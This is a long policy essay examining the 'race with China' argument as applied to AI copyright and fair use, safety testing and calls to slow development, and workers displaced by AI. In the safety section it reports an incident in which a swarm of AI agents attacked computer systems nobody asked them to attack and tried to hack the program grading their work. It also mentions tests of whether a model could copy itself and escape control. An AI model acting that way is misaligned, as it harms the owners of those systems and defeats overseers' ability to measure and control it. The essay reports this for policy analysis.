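On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence to train a research tool on case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Lawyers typed in questions, and the tool found relevant passages in court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The ruling makes the circuit slightly less favorable to developers.

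Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning is also bad news for chatbot developers. Some of it may be, but Ross was building a direct rival to the product it copied, and Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI. The decision also doesn't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing many of the suits against AI companies. The technology lobby group CCIA, in *AI and Copyrights* (2026), calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, which were still pending in November, the most important chance yet to settle the fair use question.

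The White House didn't include Trump's "not doable" in its legislative proposals. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, states that the administration believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledges that others disagree, leaves the decision to the courts, and asks Congress not to interfere. It also suggests that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without violating antitrust law, but says any such law shouldn't specify when a company needs a license. Collective bargaining would make payment more practical, since a developer could sign one agreement instead of thousands. The copyright section doesn't mention China, although other parts of the framework call for American dominance in AI.

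Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft bill that largely reflected the administration's priorities. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists copyright among the main points on which the two differ. Republicans who believe the United States must lead in AI therefore don't all agree on what AI companies owe writers.

### Sag's defense and the publishers' reply

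Sag gives the best defense of fair use as a policy for staying ahead. He starts with American court rulings that allowed companies and scholars to copy whole works for purposes that don't deliver the author's expression to a reader, such as plagiarism detection and searchable digital libraries. He thinks training is usually the same kind of use. Japan, Singapore, Israel and the European Union also permit some training without the owner's consent.

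Sag then considers what would happen if American courts rejected fair use. A trained model is easy to move and, in his view, is generally not a copy of the works it learned from. A company could therefore train in Singapore or Japan and serve American customers from there, or bring the finished model home. American authors would get nothing, and the United States would lose part of an important industry. In that case, Sag wants Congress to restore fair use.

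The possibility that companies would train abroad is a strong argument against a rule that applies only to training in the United States, but it does little to show that China would win. If OpenAI can train in Japan and sell in Ohio, it still has access to the data, and the race is not over. Moving might delay it by months, because a company can't move its largest data centers quickly, and the United States would lose the jobs and tax revenue that went with them.

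Some of Sag's examples also restrict the use of copyrighted work for training. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Singapore requires lawful access to the work. In the European Union, owners can withhold their work from commercial training. Japan's exception doesn't cover uses that unreasonably harm the owner, and the Japanese government gives the example of copying a database for AI training when the owner already sells licenses for data analysis. A developer that moved to Japan might therefore still have to pay for such a database.

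Publishers reject the idea that copyright is a handicap. The Association of American Publishers told the White House that intellectual property is an American strength, according to Publishers Weekly. The association argued that if the United States weakens copyright, other countries will feel free to do the same, and American books and films will earn less abroad. It said the copyright industries add more than $2.09 trillion a year to the economy. That total includes software, so a good part of it comes from technology companies. Publishing itself brings in nearly $30 billion.

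The association also argued that licensing helps AI startups, because they can buy good data instead of collecting it. Andreessen Horowitz believes the opposite, and both may be right about different companies. The publishers have no better figures than OpenAI does. They didn't show how many fewer books people would write if training were free, or how much licensing income they would lose if courts ruled that training is fair use. Their case against taking books from pirate sites is much stronger, because companies that can pay for data centers have enough money to buy the books.

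### Copyright and the five tests

OpenAI's argument is relevant as advice to Congress, which would have good reason to change the law if a ruling stopped American companies from training while Chinese companies continued. It has little bearing in court, where judges have to apply the four fair use factors.

The race argument is weak on how large a burden licensing would be. Lehane gave no estimate of what licenses would cost, and Google complained of lengthy negotiations without saying how long they take. The amount matters, since $1.5 billion corresponds to a few weeks and $15 billion to most of a year.

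Competition with China is a weak reason to treat all training as fair use. That rule would cover newspaper archives and photo libraries that companies can already license, and it would protect businesses with no part in the race, such as one that makes advertising jingles. Limiting past damages and setting up collective licenses would remove most of the danger that copyright claims pose to frontier developers, and authors would still receive some payment.

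Lehane answered part of the original question. He said OpenAI doesn't have to pay, and he gave a legal reason that a court can assess. But his only answer to a novelist who asks why she shouldn't share in what a company earns from a model trained on her books is that a Chinese company will use them too, which is no reason for the American company not to pay her.

In the same submission, Lehane complained that the Chinese Communist Party treats violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw," and he asked for strict security to protect the property of American AI companies. He could fairly defend seeking this protection while supporting training on copyrighted books by saying that stealing secret weights is worse than learning from a published book. OpenAI's position on opting out is harder to defend. The company had told the Copyright Office that it gave websites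 an easy way to keep its crawler from taking their content, but in 2025 Lehane objected to European rules that let copyright owners refuse. If the country needs the data too much to let owners withhold it, the same argument applies to OpenAI's own opt-out.

The race argument is substantive when companies use it against ruinous damages, the destruction of models or a licensing system too slow to use. It is a deflection when they use it as the reason to pay nothing. Competition with China may justify a lower price for training data, but the companies haven't shown that it justifies taking the data for free.

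## Safety testing and calls to slow down

When someone asks how an AI company knows that its models are safe, executives and officials cite competition with China in two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that safety rules slow American developers down. The second is that if the United States holds back alone, the danger remains and China takes the lead. By the second argument, even a rule that is easy to follow could be useless or harmful if it restrains only the United States.

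### What each argument assumes

The argument from delay has three premises:

1. Complying with the rule takes developers a lot of time or money.
2. Chinese developers would use that time to close much of the gap.
3. The harm from a smaller American lead outweighs the harm that the rule would prevent.

The second premise is weak for testing and disclosure laws, which would probably cost a frontier developer only days.

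The argument against one-sided restraint has four:

1. The danger comes from the most capable systems, whoever builds them.
2. Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped.
3. The United States couldn't check whether China was keeping a promise to stop.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than a continued race.

If all four are true, the United States shouldn't pause by itself. A pause would postpone the danger only until Chinese developers caught up, and by then Americans would have less influence over what happened next.

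Testing is different because it does some good even if China does nothing. Suppose a test finds that a new American model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and the developer fixes this before release. Everyone who would have used that model is safer. A duty to report incidents also works without Chinese participation. If a company's AI agents break into someone else's computers, a prompt report helps the victim and lets other developers look for the same fault. Liability law determines who pays for the damage, which a hospital that has lost its patient records needs to know whether or not China has a similar law.

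The argument against one-sided restraint has some force against testing. If a criminal can download an equally capable Chinese model with no safeguards, an American model's safeguards do little to stop him. But the newest American models are months ahead, so testing them covers some abilities not yet available elsewhere. Tests can also reveal faults that harm a company's own customers, such as agents that ignore instructions.

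A rule can also amount to a pause. An agency might require a license and never grant one, or a court might award damages so large that no company would dare to release anything. The argument about the race with China applies in full in these cases, because a developer cannot comply and keep working.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked U.S. senators for more regulation. Senator Lindsey Graham asked him, "Do you agree, Mr. Altman, that these tools you're creating should be licensed?" Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this," and agreed that an agency should be able to take a license away (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

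Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license work above a certain level of capability, tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.

Graham also brought up China, saying that without doing something about it, "you'll never quite get this right." Altman replied that there had to be some set of controls with global effect, though not necessarily a world organization. Earlier, when Senator Dick Durbin asked another witness how to regulate AI from outside the United States, Altman had volunteered that America should "lead here and do things first." He thought American influence over the chip supply could help get other countries to cooperate. In 2023 he treated Chinese competition as a reason to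 add international rules after American ones, and he didn't ask Congress to wait for China.

Altman was less direct about liability. Graham asked, "if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise. When Graham pressed him, he addressed the question, though still vaguely, saying there needed to be "clear responsibility by the companies."

By May 2025 Altman opposed the kind of approval he had proposed two years earlier. At the hearing on "Winning the AI Race," Senator Ted Cruz asked how much it would harm the race if the United States adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of government approval before release. Altman said it would be disastrous. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and tests. According to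 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft, all said yes.

Altman was answering Cruz's question about the race, so his reply wasn't a deflection. Competition is also relevant to requiring approval before release, since approval could take months. But the word "disastrous" doesn't indicate how many months of delay he expected, or how many the country could tolerate. Taken literally, his request for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" would rule out even a two-day test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, because every test takes some time.

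The change since 2023 may have a good explanation. OpenAI had few close competitors when it released GPT-4, and Altman told senators that the company had spent more than six months testing the model first. By 2025, a wait that long could have set the company back much more. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Altman told Cruz that the United States was still ahead but that China wasn't far behind. A smaller lead is a reason to prefer faster tests, but it doesn't explain why the government should have no power to stop a model that fails them.

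The other executives' support for standards suggests that they didn't regard every safety measure as a handicap. In written testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Intrator warned that states might define the same terms differently, which would force companies to design alternative products and put American companies at a disadvantage in the race. He didn't estimate the cost, but his complaint fits his answer to Cantwell, because common standards could reduce such conflicts. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* reports that Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. On that view, standards may help an American company, since a foreign hospital is more likely to buy a model if it can see how the model performed on a respected test.

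### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The dispute became much sharper in September 2026. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since roughly that summer. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

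The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He may be wrong about the timing or the scale, but the incident alone raises ordinary accountability questions, such as who has to report an attack like this and who pays for the repairs.

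Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on cooperation, so the plan roughly follows the distinction between checks that work even if only one company adopts them and restraint that may work only if others join.

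Amodei also put a limit on the slowdown. As Bauschard (2026) summarizes it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This limit makes his goal hard to reach. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months. If L is the American lead and s is the Chinese delay as a share of the American delay, the United States can slow down by at most L / (1 − s) without falling behind China.

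| Chinese developers' delay, as a share of the American delay | Longest American slowdown with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 42 percent | 12 months |
| 50 percent | 14 months |
| 71 percent | 24 months |

In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) expects Chinese developers to slow down too, even without an agreement, because they learn from American models. Hyams is a former chief executive of the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political committee that supports AI safeguards. He doesn't estimate how much Chinese developers would slow down, but the effect would have to be large to give Amodei even one year, and by then the United States would have no lead left. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a longer initial lead or real Chinese cooperation.

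Export controls could lengthen America's lead over China. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in December, on Anthropic's behalf, that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If so, Congress can do more to protect the lead by restricting chip sales than by excusing American companies from safety tests.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that the main American advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI as China has, and that slowing down need not reduce it. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could speed up again if China came close.

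Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, which is a serious problem for his argument. If five American companies divided a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. His argument makes a moderate slowdown look less dangerous than a comparison of models suggests, but it depends on chip policy that the developers don't control.

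### The administration's replies

President Trump believed the country had to win the race. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes his concern that a country that failed to win would be "put in a very bad position" and reports that he called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down has no benefit, and even a small disadvantage is reason enough not to do it. But this argument depends mostly on the danger being a hoax and very little on China, so Trump would need to explain why an incident like the one at OpenAI couldn't happen again on a larger scale.

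Amodei supported his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous by citing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had taken a position before the essay appeared. In May 2026 reporters asked Bessent about the risks of advanced models and whether the government needed to do more to protect infrastructure and banks. He said that the United States led the world in AI and that officials were working on "the exact calculus between innovation and safety," according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

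The five tests give different results for the three men:

| Test | Trump | Bessent | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High for a pause, low for outside evaluators | High for a pause, low for protecting banks | High, because he uses China to limit a slowdown |
| Size | No estimate of the delay | A "calculus" without figures | A slowdown no longer than the American lead |
| Fit | Too broad if it excuses companies from testing | Unclear, because he names no rule | Good, since evaluators can start at once |
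| Remainder | Denies the danger | Says officials are working with the companies | Says who should check the companies |
| Consistency | Weak, because his administration reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China | Mixed, because he also supported talks with China on safeguards | Fairly good, because Anthropic accepted evaluators first |

The chip sales are less damaging to Trump's position if he means the race for adoption and not the race to AGI.

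House Speaker Mike Johnson relied on arguments that don't mention China. Phillips quotes him as saying that legislatures reflexively resort to "red tape and hyper-regulation," and that "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years." The complaint about red tape is a reason to write a short, clear law. The reassurance addresses only the worst fear about AI, not less serious harms such as an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals for a week.

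Cruz said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. Most Americans would probably agree, as long as the robots obeyed their owners. Amodei was partly concerned that they might not obey, and then the owner's nationality would offer little protection. Cruz seems to take that possibility seriously too, because he was working on a bipartisan bill on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

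Vice President JD Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them," as TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. If he was right, the companies evidently expected to survive some regulation. Their request doesn't prove that a particular rule is good, since a large company may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. TechRadar also noted that although Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed pacing, nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

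In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. He argued that somebody other than the companies should set the terms of any slowdown, because an agreement could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect. This objection applies even if Amodei is right about China.

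On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

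The accord weakens the argument about delay, because companies that agree to outside audits can't easily maintain that audits would lose them the race. They could still object to a law on the grounds that it is harder to change than a promise and that a regulator may add requirements later. But a company can break a promise when an audit threatens an important release.

By November Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He used the argument against one-sided restraint to oppose a pause, but still asked Congress to require tests. A speed limit is more restrictive than testing and less restrictive than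 a pause, and its supporters would still have to show how much of the lead over China it would use up.

### Whether removing safeguards makes the country safer

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that removing safeguards weakens national security. Its author, the law professor Gilad Abiri, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposing view that every extra month of speed is worth more to security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He says this view holds only if a lead would last, rules slow companies down substantially, and going faster brings a net gain in security. He finds no such gain in the short, medium or long term.

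Abiri's main short-term worries are cyberattacks and propaganda. He wants to keep liability for harm, duties to disclose the use of AI, and checks on where digital content comes from. Labeling AI content would help less against propaganda than he suggests, because a foreign propagandist can run a downloaded model that adds no label. His case is better for cyberattacks, because American models are ahead in hacking and an attacker who couldn't misuse them would have to settle for something weaker.

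The medium-term danger is that AI will help small groups make biological weapons. One safeguard he wants to keep is screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which check whether an order matches a dangerous organism. This is the best part of his argument. Screening works whichever country's model the customer used and takes no time from AI developers, so competition with China is no reason to drop it.

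Abiri argues that, in the long term, a race without rules would lead countries to deploy AGI they can't control. If control is that difficult, winning would be worth very little, because the winner couldn't safely use what it had built. If control turns out to be easy, a lead is valuable and delay has a greater downside. Nobody knows yet how difficult control will be, which is a reason to test systems before relying on them.

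One of Abiri's main arguments is that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety for a lead soon has neither. This also works against him, because if capabilities spread that quickly, a safeguard on American models protects people for only a few months, until someone releases a similar model without it. Software companies can use those months to repair weaknesses, and health officials can use them to prepare for particular diseases, but the benefit is temporary unless other countries adopt safeguards too.

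He also claims that regulation often helps innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car companies Tesla and BYD. The comparison is weak, because limits on pollution gave carmakers a reason to develop a new product, whereas testing whether an AI model helps with biological weapons gives AI companies no such reason. He doesn't need the claim, since a cheap test can be worthwhile without producing a new industry. He makes a good case for keeping particular safeguards, but he doesn't show that all deregulation makes a country less safe, and some changes, such as dropping a duplicate form, would harm nobody.

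### The case against slowing down alone

China is a real rival, and some of its developers openly aim for AGI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. A person can favor strict safety laws and still think it matters a great deal which government has the best systems.

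The United States also has no good way to confirm that China has stopped. A satellite can photograph a large data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running existing models for customers. Amodei himself thinks that checking an American company's promises requires evaluators with the same access as employees. Chinese and American leaders would each have to let foreigners into their most advanced laboratories on similar terms, and neither government is likely to agree to that soon.

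Misjudging whether China will stop could have serious military consequences. A country might disable an opponent's communications at the start of a war if its AI could find weaknesses in the opponent's networks faster than the opponent could repair them. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes testimony that Iran had already used weapons powered by Chinese AI against American forces. One witness's claim is little evidence of how much the AI contributed, but it suggests that American forces may face Chinese systems even without fighting China. The United States could lose an advantage it needs to deter an attack if it wrongly assumes that China will stop, but it loses a chance to reduce a shared danger if it wrongly assumes that China will continue.

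Together these points make a strong case against a long American pause without Chinese participation. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but he thinks the argument that an AI lead would bring military domination is incomplete. Drones require factories, minerals, engineers and trained units as well as AI. The military value of a lead depends on whether it provides a particular advantage, such as an attack that the other side can't detect, and whether that advantage outlasts the next model release. Racing also has military risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American interests if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

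Whether China would continue alone depends partly on what its leaders fear. If they see AI mainly as a weapon, they would gain from breaking an agreement that the United States kept. If they think they might lose control of it, they have their own reason to hold back. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatened party rule and called for more control. That could lead to slower development or just to more censorship of chatbots.

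### What Trump and Xi agreed to

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on Trump's wording.

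The announcements contained no limit on training, no required tests and no inspections. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In a November 10 speech, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

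The talks are some evidence against the claim that China won't cooperate on AI safety at all. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control. But neither China nor the United States promised to slow down, so the talks barely weaken the premise that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped.

In May, when the two governments discussed safeguards in Beijing, Bessent had offered another explanation for China's interest. He said the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). If he is right, the lead gives Washington bargaining power, which is another reason not to give up the whole lead for a slowdown.

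The incident channel strengthens the case for Congress to require AI companies to report dangerous failures to the government. American officials can't quickly warn Beijing about a failure unless the company responsible has told them about it.

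## Jobs and responsibility for displaced workers

People can lose their jobs to AI even when it works as its developer intended. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The American rate was 4.2 percent when Fortune (2025) reported his warning. In a labor force of about 170 million, that increase would put roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

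Amodei said that the producers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest" about this. That duty only partly answers the accountability question. It requires companies to warn people, but doesn't settle whether anyone owes anything to workers who have already lost their jobs.

### What Vance, Huang and Karp said

In May 2025, shortly before Amodei's warning appeared, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance about people feeling obsolete. Vance answered without mentioning China. He said that new technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them, and that the country has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine was invented. He expected truck drivers to work better hours, sleep more and earn higher wages.

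China came up only when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This argument against one-sided restraint was relevant, since Douthat had mentioned the arms race himself. A summary that merged this answer with Vance's answer about jobs would wrongly suggest that he had used China to avoid the subject.

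His answer about jobs has other problems. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Employment in a job can apparently hold up for decades after a machine is introduced and then fall quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, objects that tellers could move to tasks the cash machine couldn't do, whereas AI may learn the new tasks too. He also found it hard to believe that self-driving trucks wouldn't reduce the number of truck drivers.

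Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also answered directly. John Hamre, the head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked him about people's anxiety over "the dark side of AI" at a CSIS event in December 2025. Huang replied that some jobs would become obsolete, new ones would appear and every job would change, according to the transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).

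Huang then distinguished a job from the tasks it involves. A prominent AI scientist had predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs within five years. Huang said that AI now helps read scans on every radiology platform, yet there are more radiologists than before, because studying a scan is only a task and the job is to diagnose disease. He was still making this argument in July 2026, when he told startup founders that "many tasks will be automated away" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

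Huang talked about China for much of the event, but not in this answer. The distinction between tasks and jobs explains why early predictions about radiologists failed. It doesn't show that the number of radiologists will keep growing, because someone could have made the same argument about bank tellers in 2007, before their numbers fell.

Huang and Vance both answered with a forecast about the total number of jobs. Andreessen Horowitz's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* does the same, arguing from history that productivity gains enlarge the economy and the labor market. Even if all of them are right, a 55-year-old claims adjuster may lose her job and never earn as much again. Slow Boring compares this to trade. Moving parts of the car industry to Mexico made it more productive, but some American towns lost their main employers, and Vance would never accept "productivity" as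 an answer to those towns.

Vance had sided with the towns two months before he spoke to Douthat. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he told technology leaders American workers distrusted new technology because so many manufacturing jobs had gone abroad and "their leadership has failed to serve them." If workers who lost their jobs to imports deserved better from their leaders, workers who lose their jobs to software seem to deserve the same.

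Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, comes closest to applying the race argument to jobs. In March 2026 he told CNBC that AI would reduce the economic power of "humanities-trained" voters and increase that of working-class people with vocational training, according to Futurism's *Woe Is Men*. He called the technology socially dangerous and said the "only justification" for it was that "if we don't do it, our adversaries will do it" (*Palantir CEO Says AI Will Take Power Away From Democratic Voters* (2026)). He didn't name China in that sentence, but he had said in Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) that either the United States or China would be "the dominant player".

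Karp's trade-off argument is fairly candid, since he admitted the harm and said what he thought outweighed it. He also said the country had to agree on what to do with the technology and how to explain it to people, but this leaves open what it should do for those who lose out. He had been more reassuring at Davos two months earlier, where he predicted "more than enough jobs" for a country's own citizens, especially those with vocational training (Bloomberg, *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete*, 2026).

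Few full exchanges on this subject are on record, and a few interviews with three prominent men are too little evidence to conclude that others rarely deflect. But the interviews do suggest why a speaker might not bring up China when asked about lost jobs. Arguing that the race justifies job losses requires admitting that they will happen, and a speaker who expects plenty of work for everyone has no reason to make that argument.

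### The argument that the jobs will go anyway

The race argument about jobs has four steps:

1. AI will do some work more cheaply than people can.
2. Chinese companies will use it for that work even if American companies don't.
3. Customers will then buy from the Chinese companies.
4. American workers will therefore lose their jobs anyway, and the profits and tax revenue will go to China.

Huang gave good reasons to believe the second step, though he was talking about competition in general, not layoffs. He said at CSIS that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution". His example was electricity, which he credited Britain with inventing but which the United States put to use faster and more widely. Hamre observed that half of the robots installed worldwide the year before were in China. Huang expected China to be very good at robotics, partly because its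 severe shortage of workers gives it a strong reason to automate.

The argument depends on its third step, which requires a Chinese company to be competing for the same customers. Such competition varies a lot from one job to another.

The argument from competition with China is strongest in manufacturing. In a hypothetical Ohio factory, 100 people make electric motors, and a Chinese competitor automates and cuts its prices. The Ohio factory can keep 40 workers if it automates too, but otherwise it will lose its customers and close. A law that prevented it from automating would therefore harm the workers it was meant to protect. A tariff might keep the factory open without automation by protecting its American sales, but American customers would pay more, and the tariff wouldn't help the factory sell motors in Brazil.

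Office work is harder to classify. A Chinese company can write software for a customer in Chicago. But an American insurer that replaces its junior claims staff is mostly competing with other American insurers, so the pressure to automate is largely domestic. If Congress required every insurer to give displaced staff a year's pay, none would gain an advantage over the others. Slow Boring predicts that AI will affect white-collar work first. If so, competition with China is a weak excuse in the case of many of the entry-level jobs Amodei warned about.

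The argument is very weak for local services. A company in Shenzhen can't undercut a nurse in Cleveland or a trucker who drives from Cleveland to Columbus. It might sell the software that drives the truck, and Americans have reasons to care whether that software is Chinese. But an American trucking company, subject to American law, would still decide whether to replace the driver.

Local work does affect exporters indirectly. If trucking makes up 5 percent of the cost of a motor, and driverless trucks would cut the price of trucking by 40 percent, keeping the drivers makes the motor about 2 percent more expensive than it could be. That would matter to a factory with thin profits, but it is a much smaller effect than losing every customer to a cheaper competitor. Anyone who bases an argument on this effect should give the figures.

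It can be hard to tell afterward whether a worker lost a job to competition or to automation. The writer Yascha Mounk asked the economist David Autor about this in the case of the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, some of which automation might have eliminated anyway. Laid-off workers need much the same help in either case.

### What the workers could still be owed

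Even if the argument is entirely right about the Ohio factory, sixty people still lose their jobs, and they may need notice before the layoffs, an income while they look for work, and retraining. Providing these doesn't require the factory to delay automation.

The United States has accepted this reasoning before. For decades, its Trade Adjustment Assistance program paid for retraining and income support for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, until it stopped taking new applications in 2022. Those workers qualified for help because their jobs had gone abroad. In the race argument, the threat that jobs will go abroad is a reason to let employers automate. These positions are compatible, so someone who accepts the race argument has no obvious reason to reject the program's rationale.

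Competition affects who should pay. If the factory saves $60,000 a year on each of the 60 jobs, it saves $3.6 million a year before the cost of the machines. A one-time payment of $30,000 to each worker would cost $1.8 million, or six months of those savings. But if the Chinese competitor has already lowered its prices, the factory may have to pass most of its savings on to customers, leaving too little to pay the workers. In that case the government should probably pay from general taxes, since the public gets the cheaper motors. An insurer with no foreign competitors could not use this reason to avoid paying its own displaced workers.

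Giving workers advance notice of layoffs costs less. Federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to announce large layoffs 60 days ahead. A company can install and test its new software during that time, so the main cost is the workers' wages.

Retraining is less certain to work, because nobody knows which jobs will last. Huang said that American industry would be larger if it had more workers, and Karp expects vocational skills to gain value. If they are right, teaching a former office worker to maintain factory machines is a sensible use of public money. Retraining may not suit a 60-year-old, though. Money may not be enough either. Mounk suggested to Autor that a laid-off factory worker whose lost income was fully replaced would probably still be left with "a sense of no longer being necessary".

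Automation could strain Social Security and Medicare at any speed of adoption. Slow Boring notes that payroll taxes finance both programs, so if wages shrink as a share of the economy, the programs run short of money sooner, even while the country gets richer. Congress could make up the difference by taxing something else, and the race argument matters to the choice of tax. A tax on each robot or unit of computing power would make automation more expensive and might slow it down, while a general tax on profits or consumption would not single it out. Competition with China may therefore be a good reason to reject a robot tax, but not to leave the gains from AI untaxed.

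Support for displaced workers might even speed up adoption. Huang told Hamre that about 80 percent of people in China would say AI is likely to do more good than harm, and that in the United States it would be the other way around. He gave no source for the figures, and he blamed "science fiction" descriptions of AI for causing so much concern. Some Americans have the more ordinary worry that they will lose their health insurance and their house. Sebastian Mallaby argues on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast that policymakers have three partly conflicting goals: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and sustaining innovation. Reliable help for displaced workers could serve all three, provided it isn't financed in a way that discourages automation.

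Nathaniel Persily, a co-director of Stanford Law School's AI initiative, said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force. The race argument is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the United States lacks one.

### A bill to count the layoffs

On November 5, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). According to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), a statement from Warner's office, the bill would make big companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor about layoffs connected with AI, and the department would publish the results. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* adds that the reports would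 be quarterly and would also cover new positions and retraining.

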